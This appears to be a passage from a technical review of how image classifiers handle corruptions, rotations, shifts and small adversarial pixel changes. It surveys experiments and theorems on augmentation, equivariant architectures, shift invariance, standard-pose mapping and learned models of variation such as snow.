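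If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions chosen to be different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from the existing benchmark by a related measure. They set the strength of the new corruptions so that a network with default augmentation would have about the same error rate on both benchmarks. The table gives error rates in percent.

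| Augmentation | ImageNet, old | ImageNet, new | CIFAR-10, old | CIFAR-10, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | – | – |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | – | – |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, improved on default augmentation by 8.8 points on the old ImageNet benchmark but by only 1.1 on the new one. The blending method AugMix improved by 8.9 points on the old benchmark and 5.3 on the new one. The adversarial noise method of Rusak and colleagues improved by 9.3 and 3.8 points, although that network also had different training settings. Some of the benefit therefore carries over to new changes, and more of it carries over from broad mixtures of alterations than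 from a single kind of noise.

Five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different design, showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder. The averages depend heavily on which corruptions the benchmark contains. With two of the ten corruptions left out, the error rate would have been 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, against 57.4% for default augmentation.

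*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports a similar result for photographs overlaid with half-transparent masks of geometric patterns. ResNet-50 networks trained further on such pictures were also robust to masks of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to masks in new colours. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to making networks robust to corruptions.

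### Small pixel changes and rotations

Adversarial training has similar limits. In the experiments described earlier, networks trained against small ℓ∞ changes gained little or no robustness to rotations and shifts. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, tested two kinds of geometric change on three image datasets. As they strengthened ℓ∞ training, accuracy rose under an attack that warps a picture locally, moving neighbouring pixels by small amounts, but tended to fall under rotations and shifts of the whole picture.

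Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that in one simple task the two kinds of robustness are nearly incompatible. Each input belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of d + 1 numbers arranged on a grid like pixels:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N\!\left(y,\tfrac{1}{\alpha^2}\right),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

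Here 𝒩(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The number x₀ is strong evidence for the class, and each of the others is very weak evidence. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak number has a mean of only 0.02 or −0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, but their sum has the right sign 97.7% of the time, the same as x₀ alone.

An ℓ∞ adversary may change every number by 2η, which is 0.04 in this example. That is enough to reverse the average of all 10,000 weak numbers, but it hardly affects x₀. A classifier must therefore rely on x₀ to withstand this attack.

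A rotation or shift rearranges the numbers. The weak ones are interchangeable, so the adversary's only effect is to move x₀. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move it to N = 49 positions. Each shift also puts a different weak number in x₀'s usual place, so the adversary can nearly always find a shift that puts a misleading number there.

Now compare an input of class −1 after the ℓ∞ attack with an input of class +1 after a well-chosen shift. In both, the weak numbers lean towards +1, and the usual place of x₀ holds a value near −1. The shifted input does contain the real x₀, with a value near +1, but many of the weak numbers have similar values and hide it. A classifier can barely tell the two inputs apart, so whichever answer it gives will be wrong for one of them. The theorem states that for every classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least

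$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong exactly half the time, so for large N no method does much better than ignoring the input.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of how the inputs vary. So in this task, a classifier's failure to be robust to both changes doesn't show whether it has learned how those changes affect the inputs. Photographs and digits are different because the evidence for their class isn't confined to one movable pixel. People can read a tilted digit and a faintly noisy one equally well.

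Tramèr and Boneh also found a much milder conflict in experiments on real images. On CIFAR-10, they limited pixel changes to 4/255 and let the adversary choose, for each picture, between a pixel change and a rotation with a shift. A network trained only against pixel changes classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under pixel changes alone, but only 8.7% when the adversary had the choice. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture raised accuracy against the choosing adversary to 65.7%, about 5 points short of the 71.0% it could have reached without any conflict. On MNIST, the same training reached 83.8%, compared with a possible 91.4%.

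The CIFAR-10 networks trained on both attacks classified all their training pictures correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that these networks memorized more because they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

### Changes in combination

Robustness to two changes separately does not guarantee robustness to both together. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, rotated and shifted each CIFAR-10 picture using the most harmful combination from a grid of 300, then added an ℓ∞ attack. To a person, the attacked picture looks the same as the one that was only rotated and shifted.

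They trained all their networks with TRADES, which penalizes changes in the output, much like the method Yang and colleagues used. The networks differ only in how the altered copy was chosen during training. The table gives percent accuracy at the highest penalty weight they tried.

| Altered copies in training | Unaltered | Pixel change | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
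| Pixel change | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Worse of the two | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Both together | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Random choice of all three | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The network trained on the worse of the two changes withstood either one on about half of the pictures, but both together on only 14.3%. If it had learned separate rules for ignoring faint pixel changes and small rotations, it could have applied one after the other. This suggests that it had learned to ignore faint pixel changes mainly in upright pictures.

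Training on the combination alone worked less well than switching at random between all three kinds of alteration. The figures in the last column may be too high, because the search found the worst rotation before adding the pixel change and could miss a milder rotation that does more harm when combined with the pixel change.

Rowe and colleagues prove that in a version of Tramèr and Boneh's task, no linear classifier can do better than guessing against the combined attack if the adversary can move the strong feature to one-eighth of the positions. They note that deeper networks may escape this limit.

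### Pictures framed in unusual ways

A network may also fail to apply a learned invariance to a new picture. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this by shifting pictures by a single pixel. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six ready-made networks, all trained on randomly placed crops. They applied the same shift to every picture rather than searching for a harmful one.

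When they cropped the photographs as in training, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label in 6% of cases for one version of ResNet-50 and 14% for another. When they instead shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels across and placed it on a black background, moving it by one pixel changed the label in 20% of cases for one version and 29% for the other, although a person could not see any difference.

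The design of these networks only partly prevents this. They are *convolutional*, meaning each layer applies the same small filters at every position, but to save computation they keep the results for only some positions. InceptionResNetV2, one of the six, keeps one in 60 in each direction, so its design guarantees the same answer for only one shift in 3,600, and it has to learn invariance to the others in training.

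Azulay and Weiss suggest that training teaches a network invariance to shifts only for typical pictures. Photographers usually put their subject in the middle and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, are close-ups of the dog's face. A network can reach zero training loss by ignoring shifts in such close-ups, so the loss gives it no incentive to also ignore shifts of a small dog in the corner of a garden.

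To test this, they scored each new picture by its similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, measured with a network's internal features. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical pictures, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. All of these pictures used the same kind of crop as in training, so the shift was familiar and only the content and framing were unusual.

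Part of this effect could come from uncertainty, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two labels that a network gives nearly equal probability. But Azulay and Weiss found that the probability of the original label also changed more for unusual pictures. A network's confidence on a picture predicted how stable other networks would be on it, but less well than the picture's similarity to the training set did.

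More augmentation helped within limits. One CIFAR-10 network trained on enlarged and cropped pictures, and another trained on shrunken pictures placed on black. Each became more stable mainly for pictures of the sizes it had trained on. Neither showed any sign of having learned to ignore shifts in general.

### Rare classes

Many irrelevant changes affect every class in the same way. For example, a darker background doesn't change whether an image shows a cat or a dog. A network could therefore learn to ignore the background from its common classes and do the same for rare ones. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens, using Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes.

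They removed examples until 7,864 remained, with 4,828 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They made three versions of the data, one with randomly rotated characters, one with varied background brightness, and one with thickened or thinned strokes. Each training picture received a single random change that stayed the same throughout training, whereas ordinary augmentation keeps drawing new ones. In the rotated version, a class with five examples therefore appeared at only five angles. They repeated the experiment with 30 different choices of which classes were large and which were small.

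They then changed new test pictures and measured how much the network's output moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim T(x)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\big]$$

Here x′ is a randomly changed copy of x, P̂ gives the network's label probabilities, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A value of zero means the change never affects the output. For all three kinds of change, the value rose as classes got smaller. The networks had learned to ignore rotation in common characters but were still sensitive to it in rare ones.

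Showing the rare classes more often reduced the sensitivity but left a large difference between common and rare classes, because repeating the same five pictures adds no new angles. In another version of the experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes only had more altered copies of them. The trend was the same, so most of it came from how many variations of each class the network was trained on.

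Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate network, on the same unbalanced data but without class labels, to generate changed versions of a given character. It produced plausible changes of background and stroke thickness even for characters from the smallest class. They did not try rotation because they knew of no such generator that had learned it. When they used generated copies to enlarge the small classes, the classifier became less sensitive to the changes and more accurate on those classes. So the data had contained enough information about how characters vary in general, but ordinary training had not led the classifier to use it for rare classes.

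Invariance can still help when a network moves to a new set of classes. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) tests this with artificial images, in which the experimenter controls exactly which changes are irrelevant. Networks performed better on a new task if their earlier training had required the same invariances. This mattered more than the number of training examples, the network design or the similarity between the old and new classes. Networks did not learn the invariances that the new task needed if their earlier training had varied the wrong properties.

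### Larger training sets

If networks learn invariance mainly for the variations they see, a much larger and more varied training set might cover most of the variations they would otherwise miss. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 existing image networks, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. It tests them on six groups of alterations: random changes of colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, inserted objects, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and changes of artistic style. For each network, the study averages the *attack success rate*, the share of pictures the network first labels correctly but mislabels after an alteration.

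Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training data went with a success rate 3.16 percentage points lower. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters went with a rate 13.39 points lower. But the larger networks had usually trained on more data, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two, so the study also fitted both together:

$$\text{success rate}=137.67-0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

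Most of the apparent benefit of more training data disappears in the joint fit. The largest training set in the study is about 18,000 times the size of the smallest. Over that range, the fit on training set size alone predicts a fall of 13.5 points, while the joint fit predicts a fall of only 2.0.

These coefficients do not establish what would happen if the same network were trained on more data. The 36 networks also differ in design, training method and data quality, and with so few networks it is hard to separate two quantities that rise together. In CLIP, a family of networks trained on captioned pictures, versions of the same design were almost always more robust when trained on more data.

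The choice of training pictures also seems to matter. The most robust network, the largest version of DINOv2, had a success rate of 10.3% after training without labels on 142 million selected pictures. Two networks trained on about 155 times as many pictures from the web came close to matching it. DINOv2 was also among the largest networks in the study, so selection alone may not explain its lead.

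People were still more robust than any of the networks compared with them. Six volunteers labelled pictures covered by one of the strongest masks, and their accuracy stayed above 93% at every level of opacity. At the highest opacity, the best of five networks mislabelled about 13% of the pictures that people could identify.

These tests measure how well large networks perform on images with strange but fixed kinds of alteration. None of them used the network's gradients to search for a harmful change, and the study leaves open whether the same trends would hold against an adversary who chooses each pixel.

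## Networks with invariance built in

When a network learns an invariance from data, the invariance often holds only for images like those it was trained on, as the experiments with rare classes and unusual framing suggested. A designer can avoid this limit by choosing an architecture whose output stays the same under a transformation such as a quarter-turn, whatever weights training produces. Researchers can also train such a network without adversarial training and then attack it, which directly tests whether invariance brings adversarial robustness.

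### How a convolution can respect rotation

An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filter, a small grid of weights, at every position in an image and produces a map of how well the filter matches the pixels there. If the image shifts, the map shifts with it, so the layer is equivariant to shifts. It is not equivariant to rotations. For example, a filter that detects edges with a bright upper side misses those edges when the image is rotated by 90 degrees.

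Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced *group-equivariant convolutions* in 2016 to solve this problem. For quarter-turns, the layer applies each filter in four orientations and produces four maps. The four copies of the edge filter detect edges that are bright on the top, left, bottom and right. If an image contains one edge, bright on top, the strongest responses in the four maps are (1, 0, 0, 0). After a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the bright side is on the left and the responses are (0, 1, 0, 0). Each map also turns with the image, so the features change in a completely predictable way.

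Later layers take all four maps as input. Let h stand for a position together with one of the four orientations, f(h) for the input feature there, and ψ for the filter. The output at g, another position and orientation, is

$$(f\star\psi)(g)=\sum_{h} f(h)\,\psi(g^{-1}h)$$

Rotating the input by r replaces f(h) with f(r⁻¹h). Reindexing the sum then gives (f⋆ψ)(r⁻¹g), which is the old output rotated by r. Every layer of this kind therefore passes the rotation on to the next.

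The network turns equivariance into invariance at the end by *pooling*, which here means keeping only the largest or the average response over all positions and orientations. The largest response is 1 for both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so the classifier receives the same input for both pictures. Pooling earlier would discard the relative orientations of an object's parts, such as the angle between a roof and a wall.

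The guarantee covers only the four quarter-turns, which move each pixel of a square image exactly onto another pixel's position. It does not cover a 10-degree rotation, which requires calculating new pixel values from neighbouring ones.

### Small rotations and shifts

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether such networks are nevertheless more robust to small rotations. They rotated images by up to 10 degrees, shifted them by up to 3 pixels, and measured how often these changes made a network misclassify an image it had classified correctly, averaged over all the changes. On MNIST, the rate was 6.2% for an ordinary network and 3.4% for a quarter-turn network with the same number of parameters. On CIFAR-10, it was 88.4% for the ordinary network and 70.1% for the equivariant one. On ImageNet, a related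 design with rotating filters lowered the rate from 6.8% to 5.7%.

The CIFAR-10 rates look suspiciously high, and the comparison on MNIST is more trustworthy. The standard network of Engstrom and colleagues correctly labelled 60.9% of randomly transformed images, even with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Dumont and colleagues found that bird pictures almost never lost their label in the ordinary network, and inferred that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. But a network that answered "bird" to almost every altered picture would produce the same pattern and mislabel about 90% of the images in a ten-class dataset.

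A third design, the harmonic network, is in principle equivariant to rotations by any angle. On MNIST it did worse than the ordinary network. Its rate was 20.5% for rotations and shifts combined, and 4.8% for rotations alone, compared with the ordinary network's 1.2% for rotations alone. Building in a symmetry therefore did not reliably make a network robust even to that symmetry. On the wider grid of rotations and shifts described earlier, ordinary networks trained with a penalty on changed outputs matched or beat equivariant ones.

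Dumont and colleagues also attacked individual pixels with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and with DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the label changes. Both attacks caused misclassification in almost every case, and the equivariant architectures gave no significant protection.

### A report of robustness to pixel changes

Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, reached a very different conclusion. They report that equivariant networks withstand pixel attacks without any adversarial training. They compared five designs, each with 4 or 10 convolutional layers:

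- an ordinary convolutional network;
- a *parallel* network, whose first layer has an ordinary branch and a quarter-turn branch side by side;
- a parallel network with a third branch that processes the image at several sizes;
- the same three branches combined with learned weights;
- a *cascaded* network, which applies ordinary and equivariant layers one after another.

The attacks on these networks were FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step search described earlier. The three-branch parallel network did best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. In one CIFAR-100 comparison under PGD at ε = 0.01, it classified 29.6% of images correctly, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary network. At ε = 0.04, the parallel network's accuracy fell to 6.0%.

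The most striking results came from networks whose convolutional layers were all equivariant to quarter-turns. Wang and colleagues compared a 10-layer version with an ordinary, adversarially trained network. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Equivariant, no adversarial training | Ordinary, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
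| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 37.8 | 42.1 |

At ε = 0.10, the equivariant network still scored 44.9% under FGSM and 12.5% under PGD. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.03 is nearly the usual 8/255, so these figures would mean that a network with no adversarial training is close in robustness to one that has had it.

Other measurements make this hard to believe. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network without a defence, and it labelled only 0.05% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The adversarially trained network in the table also scored surprisingly high, at 54.0%, compared with 44.9% for Kamath's and 44.0% on RobustBench for the original one by Mądry and colleagues. A weak attack or a different scale for ε would explain why both networks in the table did so well.

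Wang and colleagues do not give the number of PGD steps, and both of their attacks follow the network's gradient. Such attacks can fail when the gradient is nearly zero or points in an unhelpful direction, even if an adversarial example lies close by. Testing with AutoAttack, which includes a search that doesn't use gradients, would help rule this out. The attacks they used are too weak a test to show that equivariance can replace adversarial training.

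The results also don't clearly show that equivariance is the cause. The cascaded and weighted networks contain equivariant layers too, but their 10-layer versions had almost no accuracy under PGD at the larger values of ε. When Wang and colleagues attacked images already corrupted by blur, noise or simulated weather, all five designs averaged below 1% accuracy at ε = 0.03. At ε = 0.01, the three-branch network, which had done best in the main comparison, scored 3.0%, less than the ordinary network's 7.3%.

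Their theory does not predict a large gain either. Their first theorem states that an equivariant network's outputs are equally steep at every rotated version of an image. Kamath and colleagues point out that if a network never changes its answer under a rotation, a pixel change that fools it on the upright image also fools it on the rotated image when the change is rotated too. Invariance thus gives the network the same robustness and the same weaknesses at every angle.

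According to the second theorem, equivariance reduces the network's sensitivity only to the part of a pixel change that lies along the orbit, not to the part perpendicular to it. But the orbit of an image under quarter-turns consists of four separate images, so no small change can move along it, and the theorem offers no protection against any part of a small attack. Even with rotations by every angle, the orbit would be a curve, and the theorem would cover only one of the 3,072 independent directions at each point.

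### One bright pixel and one dark pixel

Invariance can even make a network easier to fool. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple task that has two classes, each containing a single image. Both images are 32 × 32 pixels and grey (0) except at one position, where the first image has a white pixel (1) and the second has a black pixel (−1).

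If the weights w of a linear classifier have length 1, the absolute value of its score w·x is the distance from the image to the boundary. A classifier that can put all its weight on the one informative pixel gives the two images scores of 1 and −1, so its margin is 1. An adversary has to turn the dot grey to reach the boundary.

Now require the classifier to label a white or black dot correctly wherever it is, with shifts that wrap around the edges of the image. A white dot at pixel i has the score wᵢ, so for a margin of m, every one of the 1,024 weights must be at least m. But the squares of the weights add up to 1, which gives

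$$1=\sum_{i=1}^{1024}w_i^2\;\ge\;1024\,m^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\le\frac{1}{32}$$

Adding a constant to the score doesn't help, because it brings one of the two classes closer to the boundary. The best choice is to weight every pixel by 1/32, which makes the classifier respond only to the image's average brightness. An adversary can cancel the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024, about an eighth of one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. In an image with d pixels, the margin is 1/√d, so larger images are easier to attack.

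Most of this loss comes from the flat boundary. A nearest-neighbour rule that stores every shifted copy of both images is completely invariant to shifts, and its margin is √2/2, or about 0.71, because a white dot and a black dot at different pixels are √2 apart. Invariance alone therefore reduces the best possible margin from 1 to 0.71, and requiring a flat boundary as well reduces it to 0.03.

A convolutional network can have a curved boundary, but training may not produce one. Singla and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with average pooling, trained on the two images, has a flat boundary that depends only on average brightness. When they trained networks of ordinary size, a change of length about 1 was needed to fool a *fully connected* network, which has a separate weight for every pixel and no built-in shift invariance, but only about 1/√d to fool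 a shift-invariant convolutional network.

They then looked for the same effect in real images. Their cleanest experiment used MNIST digits, which are 28 pixels wide, and filters of the same width. Without padding, the filter fits over the digit in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Padding the image by wrapping it around lets the filter slide, which makes the network more invariant. The share of digits that kept their label after a random shift rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most padding. The more invariant networks were less accurate under ten-step PGD attacks.

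Comparisons between well-known networks also linked greater shift invariance to lower robustness, but they are less conclusive because the networks differ in many other ways. On ImageNet, an older network called AlexNet gave the same label to two shifted copies of a picture 78% of the time, while the other convolutional networks did so more than 85% of the time. AlexNet was more robust to pixel attacks. Vision transformers were also less shift-invariant and more robust than comparable convolutional networks. None of the comparisons shows that shift invariance prevents robustness, since adversarially trained WideResNets, which are convolutional, now withstand standard attacks on about two-thirds of CIFAR-10 images.

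Whether invariance helps or hurts depends on the data. Singla and colleagues made two artificial datasets with 2,000 numbers per input. Each class consisted of random patterns at right angles to one another in the first dataset, and of sine and cosine waves in the second. With 50 patterns per class, the average change needed to fool a network was as follows.

| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant network |
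|---|---|---|
| Random patterns | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random pattern produces new patterns that point in many new directions, and the invariant network has to fit all of them. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine already in the data, so invariance adds no new directions. In that case, the invariant network was more robust. Singla and colleagues tentatively suggest that new directions hurt robustness when they reduce the margin between the classes.

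### Rotation against pixel changes

Kamath and colleagues asked whether a network can be robust to both random rotations and pixel attacks. They proved a trade-off in a simple task similar to the one by Tramèr and Boneh. The class y is +1 or −1. A number x₀ equals y with probability p, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak evidence, with

$$x_t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac{2c_t\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right)$$

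where each cₜ is +1 or −1 and together they form a fixed pattern. A rotation moves the weak numbers around in a cycle and leaves x₀ in place, just as a quarter-turn leaves the centre of a picture in place. The adversary may change every number by up to 4/√d, according to the *Supplementary Material* to the paper. As in Tramèr and Boneh's task, that reverses the weak evidence but, for large d, hardly affects x₀.

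Let A be a classifier's accuracy under attack and R its accuracy on rotated inputs. The theorem is equivalent to

$$A\;\le\;1-\frac{1-p}{p}\,R$$

With p = 0.6, for example, a classifier that is right on 80% of rotated inputs can be right on at most 46.7% of attacked ones, because the adversary can make the weak numbers look like those of a rotated input from the other class. A rotated input of class +1 whose x₀ is −1 looks the same as an attacked input of class −1 with the correct x₀, so a classifier that labels the first correctly must get the second wrong.

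But a classifier that uses only x₀ never changes its output under a rotation or an attack, and its accuracy is p in both cases. Full invariance to rotation and full robustness are therefore compatible in this task. The theorem only shows that a classifier that uses the weak numbers to exceed accuracy p on rotated inputs must fall below p under attack.

In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, Kamath and colleagues increased the range of random rotations used in training from 0 to ±180 degrees. As the range grew, the networks' predictions changed less often when test images were rotated but more often under PGD attacks. Networks with built-in quarter-turn equivariance showed the same trend. Adversarial training with a larger perturbation bound ε made predictions less stable under random rotations and shifts.

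They also tried to make one network robust in both ways. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for VGG16, an ordinary convolutional network, with attacks of up to 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9 | 0.05 | 34.0 |
| Random rotations | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
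| Adversarial on rotated images | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5 | 0.0 | 84.0 |
| Random rotations, then adversarial | 81.0 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Curriculum | 65.0 | 36.0 | 61.4 |
| Random rotations, then curriculum | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

Training for robustness to rotations and to attacks one after the other failed, because the second stage erased what the first had achieved. The *curriculum* trains for both at once and makes the task harder in stages. It begins with rotations of up to 120 degrees and attacks of up to 2/255, then moves to 150 degrees and 4/255, and finally to 180 degrees and 8/255. The weight updates become smaller with each increase.

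The curriculum raised accuracy by 3.2 points under attack and by 7.7 points on rotated images, compared with adversarial training on fully rotated images from the start, so part of the apparent conflict came from how the network was trained. The best curriculum still fell 8.6 points short of the best result under attack and 21 points short of the best result on rotated images, so much of the conflict remained for this network.

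The table also shows that the conflict is stronger in one direction. Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points, or about 11 when the attack used 100 steps instead of 10. But adversarial training alone lowered accuracy on rotated images by less than a point compared with standard training. With standard training, this network's accuracy on rotated images was already too low to fall much further.

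### Putting every input in a standard pose

Another way to build in invariance is to undo the change before an ordinary network receives the input. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, call this *orbit mapping*. For each input, a fixed rule h selects one member of its orbit, and the network classifies that member. An input x and its rotated copy gx have the same orbit, so the rule selects the same member for both, and the network must give the same answer:

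$$F(gx)=N\big(h(\text{orbit of }gx)\big)=N\big(h(\text{orbit of }x)\big)=F(x)$$

Here N is the ordinary network and F is the whole system. The proof holds for any weights, so N doesn't have to learn anything about the change. For example, subtracting an image's average brightness makes the result independent of any constant added to all pixels.

For rotations, Gandikota and colleagues use the direction in which brightness increases. They blur the image slightly, average this direction over 1,000 points on each of two circles around the centre, and rotate the image until the average points upwards. Rotating an image rotates the average by the same angle, so all rotated versions of the image end up in the same orientation. The rule needs only one calculation, even though there are infinitely many rotated versions.

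The CIFAR-10 tests covered every angle of a full circle in one-degree steps. The last column counts only images that the network labelled correctly at every angle. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Unaltered | Average angle | Worst angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.0 | 40.1 | 1.3 |
| Random rotations in training | 85.5 | 76.0 | 44.7 |
| Worst-of-10 with a penalty on changed outputs | 71.3 | 70.3 | 52.3 |
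| Standard pose | 88.0 | 84.1 | 68.6 |
| Standard pose and random rotations | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.1 |

The standard pose improved worst-case accuracy far more than either kind of training, even when the network had never trained on a randomly rotated picture. If the invariance were exact, the average and worst-case figures would be the same. They differ because rotating a small grid of pixels requires estimating new pixel values, which slightly changes the picture and the pose the rule selects. A smoother estimation method raised worst-case accuracy for the last row from 71.1% to 76.4%.

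The problem disappears for three-dimensional shapes stored as lists of points, which have no pixel grid. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each shape's main axes with fixed directions before classifying it with PointNet, a network for such lists. PointNet then classified 78.5% of shapes correctly at every orientation they tested. When it was trained on randomly rotated shapes without the alignment, its accuracy averaged 72.9% but fell to 28.9% in the worst case.

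The result for size was even clearer. Dividing each shape by the average distance of its points from the centre gave 86.1% accuracy at every scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. Training on random sizes over the same range gave 2.3% at the worst scale. A system can therefore be completely robust to a change that was absent from its training data, if its designer can describe the change exactly.

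Alignment does not protect the system from pixel attacks. The network that receives the aligned picture is an ordinary one, and nothing in the method limits how much its output changes when that picture changes slightly. The alignment step may also give attackers a new target, because when an image has almost no average direction of brightness, a faint change to the pixels can turn the standard pose to a different angle.

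A designer also cannot write a similar rule for ε-balls. The balls overlap, so by the same chaining argument, the rule would have to give every image the same standard form.

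## Classifiers given an explicit model of variation

A designer can write a rule that undoes a rotation. Nobody has a formula for how snow changes a photograph, but a neural network can learn the change from examples. Researchers have used these learned models of variation to train ordinary classifiers, and have also turned image-generating networks into classifiers. If robustness depends on a model of variation, supplying one should make a classifier much more robust.

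### Learning how snow changes a picture

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, describe variation with a function G(x, e), which takes an image x and returns the same scene under another condition e. Training then minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{e}\,L(\theta,G(x,e),y)\Big]$$

This is adversarial training with a new perturbation set, all the images G can produce from x. If G adds e to the pixels and e has length at most ε, the set is the usual ε-ball.

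To learn G for weather and lighting, Robey and colleagues used an existing image-translation network called MUNIT. It trains on two collections of pictures, such as road signs in clear weather and road signs in snow. The pictures need no labels, and no sign has to appear in both collections. One part of MUNIT splits a picture into its content and its condition, and another rebuilds a picture from a content and a condition. To add snow to a clear picture, the system keeps the content and picks a new condition at random, in the form of eight numbers between 0 and 1. Some choices of these numbers produce light snow and others a blizzard.

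They trained classifiers with G in three ways. The simplest is augmentation, which trains on several random draws of e for each image. The second keeps only the draws with the highest loss, and the third uses the gradient to search for a harmful e. The finished classifier is an ordinary network in all three cases, because only training uses G.

The table gives percent accuracy on pictures from the new condition. The classifiers were trained on labelled pictures from the original condition, and G learned from unlabelled pictures from both conditions. GTSRB and CURE-TSR are datasets of road sign pictures.

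| New condition | Standard | ε-ball adversarial | G, random | G, worst of random | G, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, bright | 30.5 | 36.2 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |
| SVHN, high contrast | 55.9 | 57.9 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| GTSRB, bright | 40.3 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| GTSRB, high contrast | 44.5 | 41.9 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 55.1 |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
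| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

On average, augmentation with G raised accuracy from 49.0% to 68.5%, while ε-ball adversarial training left it at 48.1%. Choosing the worst random draw improved on augmentation by less than a percentage point. As with rotations, there are only a few numbers to vary, so random draws already cover the possibilities fairly well. The search was also weak. According to the published pseudocode, it compares draws by their total loss on a batch of images, so it doesn't find the worst condition for each image.

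The test pictures also favour random draws, because no adversary chose them. These experiments measure average accuracy under a new condition, not robust accuracy.

G had learned from unlabelled pictures of the new condition, which may have put standard training at a disadvantage in this comparison. Another experiment gave the other methods more labels. It used CURE-TSR, which grades its weather from 0 (none) to 5 (most severe). Robey and colleagues learned G from levels 0 and 2 and trained their classifier on labelled pictures from level 0 only, while the standard and ε-ball classifiers received labels for both levels. At level 5, the classifier trained with G scored 70.7% in snow, compared with 60.9% for standard training and 61.8% for ε-ball training. In haze, it scored 70.1%, compared with 47.5% and 53.4%.

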